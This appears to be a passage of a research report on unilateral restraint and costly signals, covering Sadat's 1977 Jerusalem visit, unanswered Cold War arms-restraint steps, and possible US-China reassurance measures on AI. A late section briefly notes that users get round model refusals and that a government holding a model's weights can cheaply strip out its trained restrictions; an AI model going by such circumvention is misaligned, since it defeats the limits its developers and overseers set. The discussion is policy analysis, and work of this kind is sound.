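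The next morning he prayed at the Al-Aqsa Mosque and visited the Holocaust memorial at Yad Vashem. He laid a wreath for Israel's fallen soldiers before entering the Knesset, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Sadat Addresses the Knesset*. In his speech he conceded nothing on territory and said another war was likely unless Israel returned to its 1967 borders and accepted a Palestinian state. But he also told Israelis that "we welcome you among us, with full security and safety". Begin offered no specific concessions in his reply. On 21 November Sadat announced that the two countries had agreed there should be "no more war".

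A peace treaty took another sixteen months. Sadat broke off political talks in January 1978, and President Jimmy Carter had to bring both leaders to Camp David, the presidential retreat, that September. They signed the Camp David Accords on 17 September after 12 days of talks, then spent six months settling the details in American-led negotiations, according to Gallup's *Skepticism Mideast Peace Proved Wrong*. In the treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to return all of Sinai.

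### What the trip cost Sadat

By speaking in the Knesset, Sadat treated Israel as a legitimate state, which Egypt had refused to do since 1948. His foreign minister, Ismail Fahmi, resigned two days before the trip, and Mohamed Riad, the next minister in line, resigned within hours.

The Washington Institute's *The Vindication of Sadat in the Arab World* describes how other Arab leaders treated Sadat as a pariah from the moment his plane landed. They shut Egypt out of official Arab gatherings and moved the Arab League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis. Egypt remained isolated until about 1987. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat at a parade on 6 October 1981. They had several grievances against him, including the peace with Israel.

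The visit harmed Sadat politically, but Egypt had as many tanks after it as before, so an Israeli analyst who counted only weapons would have seen no change. Sadat's isolation did have one military consequence. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel together in 1973, and after November 1977 Egypt could hardly count on Syria to join another war.

Sadat could not undo his visit. He could break off talks, as he did in January, but other Arab governments would still have blamed him for going, and Israelis had already watched him salute at their airport while a military band played both national anthems. Most of the visit's cost was therefore sunk, in Quek's sense. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery, whom Shoufani quotes, wrote that Sadat had endangered his life and his regime while Begin had paid nothing.

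### Israeli opinion before and after

Before the visit, Israelis had little faith in Egyptian promises. In a 1975 poll reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Israelis' views of Arab aims*, four out of five thought the Arabs' long-term goal was to exterminate them. Seventy-nine per cent expected Egypt to attack within five years of any new agreement.

The best record of how Israeli opinion changed is a continuing survey of Jewish adults in Israel's larger cities, with 500 to 600 respondents in each round. Tsiyona Peled of the Israel Institute of Applied Social Research described the survey in 1979. The percentages below are from Peled, in *Public Opinion in Israel*.

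| Survey dates | In a good mood most of the time | Israel's situation is good or very good | Government is handling the general situation well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–31 October 1977 | 40 | 22 | 55 |
| 9–11 November, as Sadat made his offer | 37 | 24 | 62 |
| 16–20 November, before the visit itself | 43 | 44 | 75 |
| 21–23 November, just after the visit | 61 | 55 | 81 |
| 18–19 January 1978, as talks collapsed | 45 | 31 | 62 |
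| 24–25 September 1978, after Camp David | 54 | 44 | 66 |

Nearly two thirds of the rise in the second column between early and late November came before Sadat spoke in Jerusalem. The news that he was really coming caused much of the rise, but people's moods improved mostly after they had seen him.

Immediately after the visit, 94 per cent believed that Egypt wanted peace. Peled gives no figure for this question from before the announcement, so the size of the change is unknown, but 94 per cent is hard to reconcile with the fears of 1975 unless many people had changed their minds. That share fell to about half within months, was 50 per cent in the winter after Camp David, and recovered to 73 per cent by mid-1979, after the treaty.

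Opinions about land changed much less at first. JTA's *Majority of Israelis Opposed to Withdrawal from Occupied Territories* reports another poll, from January 1978, in which 71 per cent of respondents rejected total withdrawal in exchange for peace treaties and 72 per cent wanted to keep the Rafah settlements, in north-east Sinai, under Israeli sovereignty. After Camp David, Peled found that 70 per cent endorsed evacuating the Sinai settlements. The visit persuaded Israelis that Egypt might make peace, but most accepted giving up the settlements only after their own government had negotiated it.

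### The psychological barrier

Sadat liked to say that 70 per cent of the Arab-Israeli conflict was psychological. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, took up the idea in a 1985 article on the Egyptian-Israeli peace process. In his account, the psychological barrier was a fear for national survival. Israelis who believed that no Arab state accepted their right to exist had reason to see any treaty as a pause before the next attack, and any withdrawal as help for the attacker. Better terms could not remove that fear, because it concerned what Egypt would do after signing, but recognition by Egypt addressed it directly.

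*Societal Beliefs and Emotions as Socio-Psychological Barriers to Peaceful Conflict Resolution*, which draws on Bar-Tal and Halperin, attributes such barriers to rigid beliefs about the enemy, which lead people to filter out evidence that could help a peace process. Dulles filtered evidence about the Soviet Union in much the same way. Sadat's visit was difficult to filter out because millions of Israelis watched it on television and had never seen anything like it. A teacher at a school for immigrants told a journalist that her pupils had suddenly seen a man they had learned to hate as "a human being", according to the journalist's recollection, published by the Wilson Center.

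The reactions to Sadat's speech also show that his presence mattered more than his arguments. Many Israelis thought the speech was as hardline as Begin's. Moshe Shamir, a member of the Knesset, complained that it was "not like his action", because it repeated all the Arabs' extreme demands. If Sadat had sent the same text by post, it would probably have confirmed what Israelis already thought of Egypt.

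Kelman presents his approach as a complement to other explanations. Kenneth Stein, a historian writing for the Center for Israel Education (2025), gives psychology an even smaller role. In his view, pragmatic accommodation dominated Egyptian-Israeli diplomacy, and American mediators concentrated on separating the two armies without trying to change what either nation thought of the other. The rapid fall in trust after November 1977 supports Stein's view. Still, the visit could be useful without changing attitudes permanently, as long as it made Israelis willing to consider a bargain that most of them had thought would end in another attack.

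### Tying one's own hands

In 1987, Zeev Maoz and Dan Felsenthal used game theory to offer a different explanation. They argued, with Sadat's trip as their example, that a state can sometimes break a deadlock by making a *self-binding commitment*, a unilateral and unconditional commitment to cooperate that it cannot easily escape.

In the first numerical example above, a security-seeking state held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. If Egypt could completely bind itself to hold back, a security-seeking Israel would be certain that Egypt would do so, and would hold back too.

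A binding commitment would reassure Israel by limiting what Sadat could do, even if Israel never learned what he wanted. Kydd's separating step, by contrast, works by revealing what kind of state has taken it. But a binding commitment only helps against a rival that is acting out of fear. An expansionist Israel would have seen a bound Egypt as an ideal target. Sadat therefore had to trust to some extent that Israel would not exploit the commitment before he could use it to gain Israel's trust.

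The visit only partly committed Sadat to peace. Egypt kept its army, and a leader who wanted to recover Sinai peacefully and fight later from a better position might also have gone to Jerusalem. The treaty did more to rule out such a plan by limiting Egyptian forces in Sinai and putting foreign observers there.

### Secret talks before the public gesture

Sadat's visit was less of a gamble than it looked because diplomatic contacts had preceded it. Begin told his cabinet on 4 September 1977 that Sadat had agreed to a meeting between Egyptian and Israeli representatives. The Romanian president, Nicolae Ceausescu, had also been talking to Begin about peace. In mid-September, Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan secretly met Hassan Tuhami, Egypt's deputy prime minister, in Morocco. According to the Israeli record, Tuhami said that Sadat thought Begin's government was strong and had confidence in it.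 He also said that Sadat would meet Begin only after Begin accepted the principle of withdrawal from occupied Arab land.

Accounts differ on how much Dayan promised in return. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *End or Begin*, Tuhami later told a journalist that he and Dayan had reached an agreement, but that Begin's hardline colleagues then wrecked it. The Israeli summary mentions only a plan to exchange draft treaties. Mahmood, in *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised*, says the secret meetings convinced Sadat to go to Jerusalem.

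These contacts made the trip less risky for Sadat by giving him reason to think Begin would bargain over Sinai. They don't explain why Israelis changed their minds, because the public knew nothing about them. Even Dayan, who had met Tuhami two months earlier, told the cabinet in mid-November that a summit could not replace full negotiations at Geneva. Either side could have denied the secret talks, so they committed Sadat to very little. On 24 November, after the visit, Begin, Dayan and two other ministers told the cabinet they thought the Egyptians genuinely wanted an agreement.

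The sequence fits Bidgood and Revill's advice to sound out a rival privately before taking a public step, although Sadat does not seem to have warned Begin about this step.

### Why Sadat's earlier steps brought so little

Sadat had been making overtures for years. In February 1971 he offered to reopen the Suez Canal if Israeli troops pulled back from it, and told a United Nations mediator that Egypt would sign a peace agreement if Israel met conditions that included leaving Sinai. In July 1972 he expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers. In early 1973 his national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, secretly told Henry Kissinger that Sadat would prefer a peace initiative that returned most of Sinai and separated it from the wider Arab-Israeli dispute. The Belfer Center's *What War in 1973 Can Tell Us About Handling Iran in 2013* points out that this is roughly what Camp David produced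 five years later.

The 1971 offer was conditional, and Sadat could withdraw it and lose little. Expelling the advisers was a sacrifice, but a poor signal to Israel. It pleased Washington more than Jerusalem, and Egypt might also have wanted to be rid of a cautious patron if it was planning to attack, as it did fifteen months later. Ismail's message was secret, so it could not reach the Israeli public.

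Israel also had less reason to listen to Sadat in 1971. Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East in Carter's White House, writes that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to consider a political alternative because she was convinced that Israel would easily win another war. The Egyptian attack of October 1973 inflicted heavy losses on Israel and ended that confidence. In *Ken Stein Interview with Joseph Sisco* (Stein, 1992), Sisco, a senior American diplomat at the time, recalled that Sadat gained serious attention only once the war had broken out. Sadat's gesture was bolder in 1977, but by then he had also shown that refusing him could lead to heavy losses. The failures of 1971 and the success of 1977 are therefore not a clean comparison between small steps and a large one.

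Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, uses newly declassified documents to explain why Sadat took the larger risk. According to *prospect theory*, a psychological account of choice under risk, people gamble more readily to recover a loss than to make a gain. Sadat never accepted the loss of Sinai and had failed to recover it by war or through American mediation. He also expected ordinary talks to fail because Israelis deeply mistrusted Arab states, so he set out to reduce their fear first.

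### What the gesture could and couldn't do

Osgood would have approved of the public announcement and of Sadat's decision to keep his army intact, but he would have wanted a smaller first step. Egypt and Israel had already tried small steps. In 1974 and 1975, Kissinger negotiated agreements that separated their forces in Sinai, but Stein says these changed the situation on the ground and not the attitudes on either side. Sadat's visit recognized Israel all at once, in front of the whole country. Recognition is difficult to give in small steps because each partial version leaves room to doubt whether the rest will follow.

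A rival can draw the wrong lesson even from a gesture that large. Israeli politicians praised Sadat's courage, but many thought he had come because he had no choice, and the two main parties argued over whose toughness had forced him. Geula Cohen, a member of Begin's party, said the visit "proves it doesn't pay to be moderate". People who reasoned this way could believe that Sadat wanted peace and still see no need to offer him anything. Within two months, even some moderates thought Israel should answer Egypt's opening demands with a hard line, according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines Average Israeli Is Confused*.

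In *Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures*, Berenji compares Sadat with Gorbachev and Atal Behari Vajpayee, the Indian prime minister who made overtures to Pakistan. All three made bold gestures when negotiations had stalled, the rivalry was expensive and the other side had a hawkish government. Berenji chose leaders who had made such gestures, so his cases are better evidence of when leaders try them than of how often the gestures succeed.

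The visit changed Israeli opinion least on the Palestinians. Shortly before Camp David, more than 60 per cent of Israelis would have returned some of the West Bank to get an agreement with Egypt, according to a poll in the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978). But in mid-1979 Peled still found 88 per cent opposed to a Palestinian state. The share of Israelis who thought the chances of a wider peace had improved fell from 88 per cent just after the visit to 39 per cent.

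Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the peace treaty, and Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai in April 1982, six months after Sadat's assassination. Relations never became warm. The BESA Center's *Israeli Attitudes Towards Egypt 40 Years After Sadat's Visit* (2017) reports that most Israelis thought the treaty was good for their security, but saw no current leaders of Sadat's and Begin's stature who could make a similar breakthrough between Israelis and Palestinians.

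## What happens when the rival does not respond?

Sadat waited six years for Israel to take his overtures seriously. During the Cold War, several governments held back in some way and got the response they wanted only much later or not at all. Some of the six steps below were attempts at reassurance, while others were budget or military decisions that people later counted as restraint.

| Step | Answer wanted or expected | What the rival did | What the restrained side gave up |
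|---|---|---|---|
| The United States stops at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles (1967) | None requested, but officials expected the Soviet force to stay smaller | Built about 1,600 | Its lead in missiles, but not in warheads |
| Nixon ends the American biological weapons programme (1969) | An international ban | Signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme | A weapon it thought had little military use |
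| Carter cancels the B-1 bomber (1977) | None requested | Went on developing bombers | About four years of work and a bargaining chip |
| Carter defers the neutron bomb (1978) | Restraint in Soviet arms and deployments | Promised only not to build neutron bombs | Some of its allies' confidence |
| Brezhnev withdraws 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany (announced 1979) | No new American missiles in Western Europe | NATO approved 572 of them | About a twentieth of its troops there |
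| Gorbachev halts nuclear tests (1985–87) | A matching American halt | Went on testing | Almost 19 months of tests |

### Steps that looked like thrift or weakness

President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber on 30 June 1977 because it was expensive and because old B-52s carrying new cruise missiles could do the same job. He asked Moscow for nothing in return. An expansionist United States might have made the same choice to save money, so the decision gave Soviet analysts no reason to think better of American aims. Critics at home complained that Carter could have traded the bomber for a concession in the arms talks then under way. President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, the same year the Soviet Tu-160 heavy bomber first flew.

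Carter did invite the Soviet Union to reciprocate his next step. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less damage to nearby towns. In April 1978 he put off producing it and said his final decision would depend on whether the Soviet Union showed restraint in its own arms and deployments. But the delay followed months of Soviet propaganda and European protests against the weapon, so it looked like a retreat. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, promised not to build neutron bombs if the United States did not. He gave up little by promising this, because the weapon was mainly meant to stop massed tanks, and NATO had far fewer tanks than the Soviet Union. He kept deploying SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe.

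Carter did more damage to his relations with West Germany. Its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had taken a political risk by supporting the neutron bomb and felt that Carter had abandoned him. NATO agreed in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe partly to repair that damage.

Brezhnev tried to stop NATO from deciding in December 1979 to deploy new medium-range missiles. In East Berlin on 6 October, he announced that up to 20,000 Soviet troops and 1,000 tanks would leave East Germany within a year. He also offered to reduce his medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. Because NATO's decision was so close, Western governments suspected that he was giving up a few tanks to stop the missiles. About 95 per cent of the Soviet troops in East Germany would stay, with most of their tanks.

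Brezhnev was also not visibly defying his generals, the kind of political risk that Bowen thinks persuaded American officials. NATO approved the missiles on 12 December but also decided to remove 1,000 older nuclear warheads from Europe. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan two weeks later ended any remaining goodwill.

### The missile ceiling and Harold Brown's remark

The United States stopped adding land-based long-range missiles in 1967, mainly because more of them would have added little to the destruction it could already cause. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had said in 1965 that he saw no sign of the Soviet Union trying to build a force as large as America's. But an American officer interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* recalled that the Soviet Union went up to 1,600 land-based missiles, and to 62 missile submarines against 40 American ones.

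American officials had not presented the ceiling as a peace initiative or asked Moscow to stop at the same number. From 1970 the United States also fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each, and over the decade it roughly doubled the number of warheads it could deliver.

Soviet commanders had another reason to doubt that the United States was holding back. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former officials recalled satellite photographs of American missile silos built close together and with little protection. Missiles in such silos might not survive an attack, so the high command concluded that the Americans meant to fire them first.

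Soviet domestic politics also encouraged the buildup. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes an interview with Vitaly Tsygichko, a senior Soviet analyst, on how Brezhnev's Politburo left weapons decisions to the defence ministry, which led to "mindless nuclear force-building". The generals also believed that they were still behind in the early 1970s, especially in missile quality and multiple warheads. A security-seeking state that thought it was behind would have kept building too, though that does not easily explain why the Soviet Union built 500 more missiles than its rival.

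American officials came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig (2008) concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that this danger never existed. The ceiling therefore did little military harm, but the Soviet build-up that followed helped ruin relations between the two countries.

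Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the best-known comment on this record, which the officer quotes as "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." Missile numbers support him, and so does some of the spending evidence. The Heritage Foundation calculated that American defence spending fell in real terms in seven years of the 1970s, and that the Soviet Union spent almost $400 billion more than the United States on new weapons between 1970 and 1980.

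But the remark suggests that American cuts encouraged Soviet building, and there is little good evidence for that. The CIA told Congress that growth in Soviet arms spending had slowed, according to Reuters' *Spending Rate for Arms Held Cut by Soviet* (1985). An earlier press report, now in the Reagan Library, said CIA analysts put the growth since 1979 well below 5 per cent a year, and some thought it might have stopped. American spending was rising quickly for much of that time. If Soviet leaders had simply been taking advantage of American restraint in the 1970s, they should have had even more reason to spend in response to this build-up. Soviet spending seems to have depended more on the country's own plans and weakening economy than on what Washington did.

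Brown's own policy was less pessimistic than his remark. In 1977 he said the Soviet build-up had not yet shifted the strategic balance against the United States, though it might create a serious situation within five years, according to NZPA's *Soviet defence build-up 'may mislead leaders'*. Two years later he argued for SALT II, a treaty limiting both sides' long-range weapons. In a speech reported in NZPA's *'Pact will save cash'*, he said the Soviet Union could have nearly a third more strategic systems without the treaty. He evidently thought a treaty could restrain Soviet building even if American cuts alone could not.

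### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. His statement, which the Meselson Archive reproduces, also supported the principles of a British draft treaty to ban such weapons. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and began converting its weapons laboratories to cancer research. It did this without waiting for a Soviet promise, as Osgood would have advised.

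Moscow at first opposed the British treaty but accepted the idea in 1971. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators then removed two important parts of the draft, on-site inspections and a ban on research. At the end of that year, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and violated it from the day it took effect in March 1975. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, and in a crisis it could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

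Nixon's decision may have briefly helped Soviet opponents of biological weapons. Some defence ministry officials thought the existing programme was ineffective and that growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that closing the American programme could have strengthened their case, because Washington had decided that the weapons lacked military value.

But the programme had two influential supporters. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, where the Soviet Union was far behind. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, wanted to keep and enlarge it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only moved their work to private companies and universities. He believes the heads of Soviet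 intelligence must have known this was false, but they may not have told the people making the decision.

The two men's ambitions explain why the programme had such strong backing, but Soviet leaders may also have had aggressive aims. According to one account that Zilinskas cites, Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would return to a much more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. In a 2013 presentation for CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, Leitenberg lists gaining an advantage over a disarmed rival as one possible motive. If that was the motive, Nixon's restraint made cheating more attractive. Some of the programme's scientists, however, thought the weapons were for use against China, and Nixon's decision did not make China less threatening.

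The United States also undermined its own signal. From about 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House staff and the CIA learned of the deception only in 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

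In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Leitenberg found no mention of it in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but those papers begin 15 years after the decision to expand, so this does not rule out that the deception influenced the decision. It was probably not the main cause, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to press for the programme.

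### What an inspector could have seen

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was fair, because an empty laboratory did not rule out that the work had moved to a university. But a better tour might have changed nothing, since the Soviet Union had decided to expand its own programme several months earlier.

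He could have learned little from the visit, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose his trust in the United States was 0.2 before the trip. A sincere United States would certainly open its old laboratories, and a cheating one might do so four times in five, since its secret work would be elsewhere. After the visit, his trust would have risen only to 0.24. If he could also have searched companies and universities, with an even chance of finding any hidden programme there, finding nothing would have raised it to 0.38.

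American inspectors would have had an even harder task in the Soviet Union. Much of the new programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. Leitenberg's presentation estimates that about 15 per cent of its work really was civilian, to provide cover. Only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, its virus institute in Siberia, were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons, though many others must have guessed.

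In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

British and American leaders and officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev, who was withdrawing his tanks from Eastern Europe as he had promised, repeatedly denied that it existed, though Soviet documents show that he knew about it. A state that keeps its promises about weapons others can count can therefore still break its promises about hidden work.

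By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing when to destroy the weapons stocks, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. But it planned to keep the rest of the programme, and advanced research continued.

The United States lost little militarily. The aircraft that would have carried Soviet biological weapons lacked the range to reach its mainland, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Western Europe was in more danger, but American nuclear weapons were a more credible deterrent than American biological weapons would have been. The treaty did more harm by giving its members confidence in a ban that nobody could check.

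A government could hide an AI project in much the same way, by shutting down a system that inspectors know about while continuing research elsewhere. Training a frontier model requires large data centres, which are easier to find than fermenters inside a drug factory. But research on better training methods needs less equipment, so it would be harder to detect, just as Soviet research was harder to detect than weapons stocks.

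### Gorbachev stops testing

On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He invited the United States to join and promised to extend the halt if it did. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, and Time magazine described the freeze as rather self-serving. The administration said it first wanted better ways to verify any limits. In a statement of 19 December, held by the Reagan Library, it pointed out that Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion at the American test site with their own instruments.

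Soviet cheating on earlier agreements gave American officials reason to distrust a new promise. Four days later, Reagan accused Moscow of breaking several agreements, including the biological weapons treaty, in a report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. His evidence about biological weapons was thin at the time, but that accusation was correct.

Verification was one obstacle, but the Reagan administration also wanted to keep testing so that it could develop new warheads and check existing ones. On 5 December, Gorbachev had told Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union if both countries stopped testing. Moscow had refused such access for 25 years, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen. But it kept testing. The following April, Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress why nobody would "catch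 Gorbachev at his word", according to the National Security Archive.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium on nuclear testing several times. The Soviet papers for his October 1986 meeting with Reagan, reproduced in the Hoover Institution's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, still listed a joint halt among the possible proposals. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

### Was the restraint wasted?

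Reagan never agreed to the halt in testing that Gorbachev wanted, but Gorbachev's moratorium made verification easier. In July 1986 American scientists working with a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. The two countries then agreed on inspections for a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The moratorium contributed to this progress by giving Moscow a reason to let foreigners in, though there were other causes.

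Most of the other steps were small sacrifices, because the state had another weapon that did the same job or did not much want the one it gave up. That made them poor signals by Kydd's standard, so a rival had little reason to respond. These failures are weak evidence about what would happen if a state gave up something it valued. The neutron bomb is a partial exception, since Carter's allies had wanted him to keep the option open.

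The choice of cases also affects how successful restraint appears. Supporters of GRIT usually begin with Kennedy in 1963 or the nuclear cuts of 1991, while opponents begin with the 1970s. The six cases here all involve a rival that did not respond as hoped, so they can help explain why restraint fails but not how often. In a broader study, Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and judged that American officials had misread four. But he chose the nine to test his theory, so four in nine is not a reliable failure rate either.

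The result can also depend on how long one waits. Gorbachev's moratorium had failed by February 1987, but the United States stopped testing in 1992, after Russia had begun another moratorium. Some acts of restraint are never recorded. Leitenberg's presentation suggests that Britain gave up its own biological weapons in the late 1950s without announcing it, so the Soviet Union had nothing to respond to. Governments must also have rejected initiatives because they expected no reply, and nobody can know how many would have worked.

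## Which AI steps could reassure a rival today, and what would they cost?

In most of the Cold War steps that went unanswered, the state gave up something it could easily do without. Many of the AI steps open to governments today have the same weakness. A state could announce a promise tomorrow and lose almost nothing, but giving up real capability might shrink its lead.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made an early application of the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They sorted possible signals by Quek's four kinds of cost. For example, keeping accounts of the AI chips in a country's data centres would be an installment cost, because the state would pay for it every year. They also warned that governments and companies can send signals unintentionally and that rivals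 can misread intentional ones.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make a preventive attack on itself less likely by convincing adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think any single near-term measure would probably be inadequate but that several together might be enough, partly because the rival does not have to be fully convinced. Suppose a Chinese planner sees a 30 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent chance of such a threat. If American measures halved the last figure, the result would be 3 per cent. The planner would still distrust the United States, but might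 now think that starting a war was the greater risk.

### Promises about sabotage and human control

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He was responding to *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under the plan, each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know when to strike, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven advances.

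He proposes instead that the United States make the promise part of its official doctrine and be open about its military posture. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence about the rival's progress, continued investment in AI and, above all, defences that let society withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

If Mazarr is right that such attacks are barely possible, a state gives up very little by promising not to make them. A leading state that planned to dominate others would happily exchange such promises, because it could then finish its work undisturbed. A state that is behind gives up more, namely a possible last resort, so its promise would be slightly better evidence of peaceful aims. Neither could easily check whether the other was keeping its word, since outsiders cannot see plans for a cyberattack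 and sabotage can look like an ordinary technical failure.

The defences Mazarr proposes also work against his hope for openness. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in one strike. That would make the United States less afraid of an attack, but it would also make it harder for Chinese analysts to tell how much compute the country had.

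The cost of promising to keep humans in charge of military AI is clearer, because a person who has to approve each shot may be too slow to stop a swarm of drones. But governments can word the promise loosely enough to avoid this delay. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A looser promise that humans will be "involved" would hardly change American practice.

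A rival also could not check a promise to keep humans in control of weapons. A drone that waits for a human decision looks the same in a satellite photograph as one that does not, and its owner could switch modes with a software update. An expansionist state would probably make the same promise, because it also wants to control its own weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was sensible protection against an accident, but a leader planning a war would also have wanted humans to make that decision.

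### Rules a government makes for itself

AI developers publish *model specifications*, documents that describe how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the United Nations Charter. Developers would then train their models to refuse requests that violated it.

Such training does not always work, because users often find ways round a refusal. A government that has a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can also remove the refusals cheaply. Even a government with no plans for conquest would have reason to do so, because a model that strictly respected sovereignty would be of little use for spying. Patell and Guest allow for this by proposing audits and limited access for models whose restrictions officials have removed. A rival could read the published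 specification but would not know what was running on a classified network. An expansionist state could therefore publish the same specification as a peaceful one and keep an unrestricted copy of the model.

A president would give up more by accepting tighter legislative oversight. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and normally withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the deadline did not apply to its air strikes on Libya because they did not count as hostilities.

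Lawmakers would have to write such a rule with AI in mind. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon, so it could fall outside this definition. Congress never passed the bill, or two later ones with similar aims.

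The rules on covert action leave more room for secrecy. A president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. The president can also report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest would replace the phrase with a fixed deadline. For AI-derived weapons, they would also stop the defence secretary from limiting reports on the most secret programmes to a few leaders and staff of each committee.

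An expansionist president would have a stronger reason than a peaceful one to resist these changes, and a foreign government could follow the public debate over them. That makes them better signals than a model specification, even though much of the compliance would remain secret. But a peaceful president might resist them too, since they would slow the response to a real emergency. They could also alarm the rival, because a sudden interest in who controls AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States would soon have them. China has no legislature that could restrain its leader in the same way, so it would have to reciprocate with a different kind of step, as Osgood's rules allow.

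### Giving up secrecy, chips or time

A government could tell its rival that a company had done a large training run, how much compute it used and which safety tests the model passed, without revealing how the model worked. Even this would give away some commercial secrets and perhaps the location of data centres, which the rival might want to attack.

The United States briefly had a domestic version of this rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations to the federal government. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The reports went only to Washington, so a Chinese observer would have learned little from them, but could have seen how easily a new president can end such a rule.

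An expansionist state could also disclose its commercial training runs and hide a military one, as the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind civilian research. Disclosure reassures a rival most when the rival has another way to look for unreported runs.

China could verify looser chip controls for itself, because Chinese companies would know whether the chips had arrived. The United States also could not easily take the chips back, so a later president could stop further sales but not undo earlier ones.

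By loosening its chip export controls, the United States would lose mainly strategic advantage, since American companies would make money. In May 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told investors that new limits on its H20 chip would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and said the government would receive 25% of the revenue. A sale that a state profits from is weak evidence of its goodwill. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence.

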